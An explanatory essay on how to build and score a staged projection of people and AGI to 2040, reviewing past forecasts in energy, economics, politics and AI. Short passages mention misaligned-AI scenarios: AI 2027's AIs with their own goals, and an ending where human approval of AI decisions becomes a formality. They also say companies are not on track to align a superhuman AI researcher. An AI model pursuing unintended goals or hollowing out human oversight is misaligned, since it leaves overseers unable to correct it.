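# Forecasting the relationship between people and AGI, 2026 to 2040: what a staged projection rests on

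## What a staged projection to 2040 has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A staged projection divides the coming years into successive periods. For each period, the forecaster describes a state of the world and names an entry condition, an observable event or threshold that must occur before the period counts as started. A projection for people and AGI from 2026 to 2040 has to describe what AI systems can do in each period, which work people still do, who decides what, and what the law allows.

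The entry conditions for each stage matter more than the dates. A reader who thinks the dates are five years too early can still use the projection by watching for the conditions and moving the stages to fit. A forecast without conditions, such as "By 2035 AI will be a trusted partner in most important decisions," might already be true in 2026 or might never come true, depending on how the reader interprets it.

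### Forecasts, scenarios, recommendations and staged projections

A forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and the public for such probabilities. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A scenario follows one detailed path, as in *AI 2027* (2025), a story of runaway AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A recommendation lays out a path its authors want. The AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040*, in which governments hold superintelligence back until 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a staged projection. The second of its three stages begins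 when AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company, and the third when it can do all the research.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team wanted the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. He remembered giving the particular goals of the AIs in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He also explained that if every month carries a 3% chance of something drastic, a writer who picks the most likely course for each month will always leave the drastic event out. Yet over the 168 months from January 2027 to December 2040, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97¹⁶⁸, which is above 99% if the months are independent. Filling each stage of a projection with its single most likely state repeats this mistake. A staged projection should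 instead give each stage a probability and say what happens if the stage's entry condition is never met.

Some groups write a set of scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five, with two endings each. The centre's staff listed 25 parameters, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. They dropped one combination, powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more to policymakers, though they said the combination was not unlikely. The centre describes the scenarios as "not predictive", and because of this selection they can't be used to estimate probabilities. The yes-or-no definitions are still useful for writing entry conditions.

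### What "the relationship" consists of

Nobody can be right or wrong about "the relationship between people and AGI" until someone breaks it into things that can be counted.

Work is the easiest place to start because statistical offices already measure it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, at 62%. The Centre for Future Generations sets its threshold for job loss at US unemployment at least 5 percentage points above its baseline because of AI. This threshold is closer to what people want to know but harder to check, since someone has to estimate what unemployment would have been without AI.

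Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, measures a sector's dependence on people by how much output it would lose if all the humans left. Every major sector today would lose 100%. She calls it "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%, "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. She applies this scale to AI research, and then to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. The scale suits a staged projection because its stages come in order, but no company will remove all its people to measure the loss. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy without anyone being sure of it, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

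Whichever measure of work forecasters use, they have to separate what AI can do from what people have it do. Karger and colleagues defined slow, moderate and rapid AI progress purely by capability, and warned their respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. They counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people.

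Decisions are harder to measure because no standard statistic exists. For a given type of decision, such as a loan, a diagnosis, or a change to a company's software, a forecaster could ask what share takes effect without a person's approval, how often a human reviewer changes the outcome, and how long a named person has to undo it. How often reviewers change the outcome matters because approval can become a formality. Lifland describes this in one ending of AI 2027, where the rules may still require human approval but the people giving it have little power.

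Social use is measured mostly with survey questions. About 6% of adults reported using AI for companionship in 2025, and LEAP forecasts 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The Centre for Future Generations' threshold for perceived consciousness is that at least half of the US population sees AI systems as conscious. Small changes in a survey question can change such numbers a lot, so a projection should specify the exact wording.

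Legal questions have the clearest yes-or-no answers, provided the forecaster separates rules for AI developers from rules about the systems themselves. For developers, one could ask whether there is a multilateral agreement, which the Centre for Future Generations defines as a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, that restricts the development of models above some threshold. For the systems, one could ask whether any country's law lets an AI own property or sue in its own name. The projection also needs a separate question about whether the rules are enforced.

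### AGI and the milestones near it

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, arguing that the model could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. Evidence alone will not settle this dispute, because the definition doesn't specify how much counts as "most" or who judges.

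*A Definition of AGI* uses a different standard, the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten domains, on which GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has used "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months.

Forecasters now tend to use narrower milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, set out his "minimal AGI" in an interview summarised by The Decoder (*Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). The AI Futures Project forecasts an Automated Coder (AC), a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most recent definition of AC, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,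 2026) gives newer dates for SAR and TED-AI.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | An AI agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
| AC | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | August 2026: 60% by January 2030 (Halstead) |
| SAR | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | November 2026: likely during 2027 |
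| TED-AI | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI (LEAP) | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than 5 times the cost of human labour | April–May 2026: 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

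Much of the gap between the dates in the right-hand column, 2027 for the AI Futures Project and 2050 for LEAP's experts, comes from the different definitions in the middle column, though some of it surely is disagreement. AC and SAR concern the staff of one company, which could reach both with a system that is mediocre at law or teaching. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. It also sets a price limit and requires a commercial release, so a system that a laboratory kept to itself would not meet it. LEAP's date is the year in which more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI first exists.

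Legg's milestone may not be the first that AI reaches, even though it requires only ordinary human ability. The AI must have that ability across all typical tasks, and it passes Legg's proposed test only if teams of people with full access to the system search for months and find no weak point. AI could replace a company's coders before it passed that test.

The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP did not ask its experts to assume either. The month in which a forecast was made matters too. In August, Brendan Halstead gave AC a 60% chance by January 2030. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors expected SAR, a harder milestone in their model, during 2027. They had changed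 their minds mainly because of a new METR estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. LEAP's experts had answered half a year before that estimate came out.

The wording of the definition alone can shift an AGI forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Cotra thinks a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

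The meaning of a label can also change between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, defined a SAR as a system that does the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The 2026 definition depends on whom a company would rather keep. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the definition of top-expert AI is useless until somebody says what "virtually all" tasks means, since the last few per cent may be by far the hardest. That objection seems right for anyone who wants to use TED-AI as an entry condition. A projection should give the full wording of the milestone with every date, specify who judges whether it has been met, and name a measurable stand-in wherever the milestone rests on a choice that no company will face.

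### Terms for making and scoring forecasts

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen. That choice usually determines the answer. The AI Futures Project, discussing whether AI revenue could keep multiplying until it makes up most of the world economy, concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, a base rate of 100%. It still gives the extrapolation some weight, arguing that AI could in principle do everything, which amounts to putting AI in a different reference class. No calculation can settle which class is right, but a forecaster can state the one used and show how the result changes with another.

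A forecaster's median is the date they think an event is equally likely to come before or after. It gives little information about the spread. In December 2025 Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. When a distribution has such a long tail, the mode, or most likely year, usually comes before the median. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers confused the two, comparing the modal year behind AI 2027 with a later median and reporting a bigger delay than the forecasters had in mind.

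A conditional forecast gives a probability or value that applies only if something else happens. Karger and colleagues' experts expect US labour force participation to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but that is not their forecast for all scenarios. LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI is also conditional, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thinks that is 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. LEAP's experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives roughly 2057, about seven years later than the conditional date. This is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

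Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly and comes from the meteorologist Brier's 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form, it is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

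If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each of them 70% is perfectly calibrated and scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. One who gave each of them 90% scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as giving each 50%. A third forecaster, who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that did not, scores 0.01. The third forecaster was underconfident on these ten events but far more useful than the perfectly calibrated one, who could not tell the events apart.

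A projection that makes claims only about 2040 cannot be scored until then. It should therefore also include questions that resolve in 2027 and 2028, early enough to correct the later stages.

### The starting point in December 2026

In ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues infer that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The Centre for Future Generations set its threshold for automated AI research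 at a threefold speed-up. People still choose the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, and earlier in 2026 Cotra expected that AI agents left to do AI research entirely alone would get stuck within weeks. Control lags behind capability, and Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to align a SAR, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. More than a billion people use AI, but the economy as a whole has changed much less than the models. In March 2026 Karger and colleagues described the evidence on AI's economic effects as mixed, with some signs of fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations but little in the national figures that could be distinguished from ordinary fluctuation.

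## How long-range forecasts on other subjects have fared

A projection from December 2026 to the end of 2040 covers fourteen years. The best guide to how wide its ranges should be is how far off past forecasts of ten years or more were. Few people have checked such forecasts, and the usable records come mostly from energy, economics and world politics, and from lists of inventions that futurists expected by 2000.

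### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for records of past long-range forecasts but learned little from them, as he reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He gave seven reasons, starting with vague wording. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

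Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Hardly any exercise included a baseline, meaning the forecast a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" would have given at the time. Without one, nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from one who picked easy questions. Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since usually nobody planned to check their answers. He adds that few studies could show what made some forecasters better, and that the old questions may not resemble the ones people want answered now.

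Graders can also introduce errors. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of several hundred long-range forecasts, including one from 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual share was 58.5%. The graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, found that the share had reached 55% in 1985, and marked the forecast wrong. Muehlhauser thought it was nearly right. The distinction matters for a staged projection because its entry conditions are about when a threshold is first crossed, while its stage descriptions are about the level at a given time.

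### A hundred inventions by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight experts rated all 100 on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, for a baffling one. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate. The panel gave some of its best ratings to widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

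Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to happen, though a softer reading is possible. Even so, they must have thought the items on this list more likely than the 25 "less likely" innovations on the book's second list, which they called even-money bets give or take a factor of five (between 17% and 83%). Giving every item on the main list 90% would have produced a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, while giving every item 50% would have produced 0.25.

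About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright wonders whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. That seems plausible, though the evidence here is only one field on one list.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared older American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a problem for anyone projecting the relationship between people and AGI, because they mostly have to predict effects.

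### US energy use in 2000

Energy forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s often used 2000 as their end date, so Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, could compare the forecasts with the outcome. Actual consumption in 2000 was 103 exajoules, at the very bottom of the range of dozens of 1970s forecasts collected by the US Department of Energy.

| Forecast | Issued | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Too high by |
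|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, US government | Shortly before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

Dupree and West assumed that consumption would keep growing at 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Energy use had risen in step with GDP for so long that the two seemed certain to keep rising together. After the embargo, Americans used energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped keeping pace with GDP. Working back from the official forecast of 201 exajoules at 3.6% a year puts consumption in the early 1970s at roughly 75. That forecast was 98 exajoules too high, while a forecast of no growth would have been about 28 too low.

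The oldest forecast in the table is the most accurate, so being closer to the date did not help much here. The 1963 study was about right for 1980 partly by luck, only because two errors offset each other. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and missed the slowdown of the 1970s.

More elaborate models did not help either. Hudson and Jorgenson used an econometric model, which estimates how energy use responds to prices and income. They assumed energy prices close to the actual prices in 2000 and still overestimated energy use by 63%. Later researchers could make such models match actual consumption only by entering prices several times higher than the real ones. Craig and colleagues also describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at an international research institute, reproduced the results of its multimillion-dollar energy study almost exactly with a hand calculator. He could do this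 because the results followed directly from a few assumptions.

Amory Lovins, who was arguing for efficiency and renewable energy, forecast total energy consumption in 2000 almost exactly. But his forecast had energy use falling by then, when it was rising by 1.7% a year, and included no nuclear power, which supplied about 8% of energy. Checking only the total would give the false impression that he had foreseen the energy system of 2000.

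### Economic growth, interest rates and population

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested forecasts made by statistical rules instead of people. They used about 150 years of data on each of ten economic variables, from up to 18 countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they had each rule forecast a range for the variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. They built the ranges to contain the outcome 68% of the time.

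The best rule depended on the variable. Growth in GDP per person and growth in productivity tend to return to a typical level, so a rule that starts from the latest value and drifts back towards the long-run average worked well. The median share of outcomes inside its range was 70% over 10 years and 66% over 25. Interest rates, real exchange rates and the investment share of GDP have no strong tendency to return to a typical level. The best rule for these was a random walk, which assumes no change on average and lets the range widen with time. It captured 70% of outcomes over 10 years and 72% over 25, although the 25-year results varied a lot between series. No rule was dependable over 50 years.

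Using the wrong rule made the 68% ranges far too narrow or far too wide. For the wandering variables, ranges built around the historical average, with each year treated as independent, captured 13% of ten-year outcomes. For variables that return to a typical level, the random walk's ranges captured 95% and were more than six times as wide as the historical-average rule's.

These results probably overstate the accuracy of long-range forecasts slightly, because nobody issued the forecasts at the time and an average over 25 years is easier to predict than the value in the 25th year. The 150 years of history contain at most four separate 25-year test periods per country, so the many overlapping tests provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

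Population is the standard example of something people can forecast decades ahead. Open Philanthropy lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high for the total and a little over 10% too high for the increase. The forecasters had a big advantage because about half the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1975. A single forecast is little evidence of how often demographers are wrong, but the reason this one succeeded is clear enough to apply to other quantities that change slowly, such as the age structure of a workforce.

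### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run the most careful test of long-range probability forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts after the last deadline passed in 2022.

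They had chosen questions on which change was rare but possible. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change (12%), as did 9 of the 40 border questions (23%). The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons. The last column shows what a forecaster would have scored by using the overall frequency of change as the probability for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

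| Subject | Specialists | Others | Base rate, known in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

People's forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders were more accurate than the base rate, even though the comparison unfairly favored the base rate. Specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a published reply, suggests that this is because proliferation is so technical.

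Errors grew as forecasts extended further ahead, more quickly on border questions than on nuclear ones. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that each extra year added 0.002 to the Brier score on nuclear questions and 0.005 on border questions, or 0.04 and 0.10 between year 5 and year 25. A further analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how often forecasters had given a case of real change a higher probability than a case of no change, where guessing would give 50%. Specialists reached 97% on nuclear weapons at 25 years, while the best result on borders was 86%, at five years.

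This evidence is more limited than the scores suggest. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. In Tetlock's earlier and larger study, experts had trouble beating base rates on faster-changing subjects, such as changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators.

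People often cite that earlier study for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller drop than he had expected. Experts were not very accurate even one or two years ahead, when their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the study's scale. That fell to about 13% for longer-range forecasts, which mostly looked three to five years ahead.

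### The dispute over futurists

Two writers reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022 and came to opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The research group Arb collected predictions from their non-fiction, nearly all of them for 30 years or more ahead, and graded each as correct or incorrect, with a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses. Karnofsky discussed the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Dan Luu, a software engineer, assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list and found accuracy of 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business author Patrick Dixon. Several others' predictions were too vague to score.

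Part of the difference comes from how near misses are counted. Karnofsky excludes near misses and ambiguous cases from his percentages, while Luu excludes only ambiguous cases and counts near misses as misses. Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous cases, so Luu's method would give each writer a figure somewhere between the last two columns of this table.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving that group out | Correct, counting it all as wrong |
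|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu would also throw out many of the predictions that Arb marked correct. One was that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity to the full, which no outcome could prove wrong.

The way graders combine their ratings also affects the result. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Of all their ratings pooled together, 12% were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions count as "true" when the ratings for each are averaged and rounded to the nearest grade. Luu is right that the pooled figure is misleading as a share of accurate predictions, because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. Karnofsky acknowledges that the record was poor, reporting that verdicts of false or weakly false outnumbered those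 of true or weakly true by almost three to one.

Luu graded nine predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge. Yegge scored 50% on the predictions as written, and between 78% and 89% with credit for getting the direction right.

Luu accepts, though, that the three science-fiction writers would still do much better than Kurzweil, Kaku or Dixon under strict grading. In Luu's view, the worst futurists applied one big idea, often exponential growth, to every subject, while the more accurate predictors knew their field in depth. But Luu picked the accurate predictors from memory, so that comparison is weak.

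Karnofsky and Luu also judge forecasts by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make non-obvious claims about the distant future and be right reasonably often, and he agrees that past forecasters were overconfident. Stuart Armstrong came to a similar view in *Assessing Kurzweil*, where he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at judging his own record. Luu asks whether a reader can rely on a prediction as written. Luu's standard is the right one for entry conditions, because a condition that is nearly met is still unmet. Karnofsky's more generous reading supports only the weaker conclusion that the stages are worth writing down. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu had a baseline to compare with, which was one of Muehlhauser's objections.

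### Setting the ranges to 2040

Forecasts should have the narrowest ranges for quantities that are already largely fixed, such as the number of adults in 2040. Rare changes in slow-moving institutions come next, because people have at least predicted them better than base rates would. Quantities that depend on how people respond to prices, shocks or new technology need much wider ranges, as the energy forecasts showed. Forecasters should also be less sure of a technology's effects on society than of whether it will arrive, based on Wise's evidence.

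How a range widens with distance depends on the kind of quantity:

- For something that wanders, like an interest rate, take the typical size s of a one-year change. If the yearly changes are independent, the 68% range after t years is roughly today's value plus or minus s√t. Fourteen years ahead, √14 is about 3.7, so a rate that usually moves by 1 percentage point a year needs a range of ±3.7 points.
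- For something that grows by a percentage, put the range on the growth rate and compound it. Growth of 3.6% a year instead of 1.2% makes a difference of 39% after fourteen years. If the choice is between doubling every 12 months and doubling every 18, the difference is 25-fold.
- For an event that either happens or doesn't, convert the base rate to the right number of years. Tetlock's border questions had a 23% rate of change over 25 years. With a constant yearly risk, that becomes 1 − (31/40)^(14/25), or about 13%, over fourteen years.

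Disagreement among experts is a poor substitute for these calculations. The energy forecasters of the 1970s disagreed widely, yet the outcome fell at the edge of their range because nearly all of them assumed the same relationship would hold.

It also helps to write down some simple forecasts before making a judgement. "No change" is hard to beat for interest rates and exchange rates. For growth rates, a return towards the long-run average does better. Extending a trend works while whatever drives it continues, as it did for computing after 1967, but fails badly when that stops, as it did for energy after 1973. A forecaster who extends a trend to 2040 should therefore name what drives it, say what would stop it, and give the probability of that happening.

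## How forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions, depending partly on what they were forecasting. Early forecasters expected too much. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" (people often date the remark to 1965). In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they found that experts contradicted each other, that expert predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and that many predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. LEAP's conditional median of 2050 falls in the same range, which is a reason to ask what evidence the experts used, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

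Some people who run AI companies still expect too much of AI. In 2025, Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of all code by December. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) points out that none of this had happened by mid-January 2026. Since about 2020, forecasters outside the companies have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it, at least on tests of ability.

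### The 2022 tournament

The best record of this mistake is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). In 2022 the institute's tournament gathered 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance, and the table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

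| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so the table is closer to a record of one bad miss than of four. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four outcomes happening only if they were independent.

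The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. So general pessimism about technology does not explain why they underestimated AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The median of all forecasters' answers was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. LEAP's experts have since repeated the mistake of underestimating progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, their median forecast for 2026 on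 a set of hard programming problems was 14%, but a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

### Cotra's forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, the most influential AGI forecast of its time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when that much would be available. For the first estimate, she averaged several comparisons with biology, from the computation in a human brain to the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. For the second, she projected the growth of "effective compute", the computation a company can afford multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Her median date was in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

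Critics mostly attacked the biological comparisons, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. The big error was Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a narrow task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

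Smaller errors in the same direction added to this one. Effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. The growth needed was very roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date is in line with what many forecasters now believe, but this agreement can't show the model is right, because nobody has yet built AGI.

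Cotra put the chance of AGI arriving as early as forecasters now expect at less than 10%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her for using single values for growth rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have made early dates look much more likely.

Cotra has since made shorter-range forecasts. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year pointed to a little less than 20 hours, but she chose 24 because recent progress looked faster. By March that already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had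 estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so most of the growth the trend predicted for the year had come in the first weeks. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

The estimate of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on the 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

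Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving five an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and organising a wedding was far off. Among the unlikely tasks, she thought AI had matched the spirit of one, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, although it might not have been able to write the paper. AI had therefore achieved about three of the likely tasks and one of the unlikely ones, compared with the four and one that a calibrated forecaster would expect by December. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had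 predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule.

### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people for forecasts about AI in 2025. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

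| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
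| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
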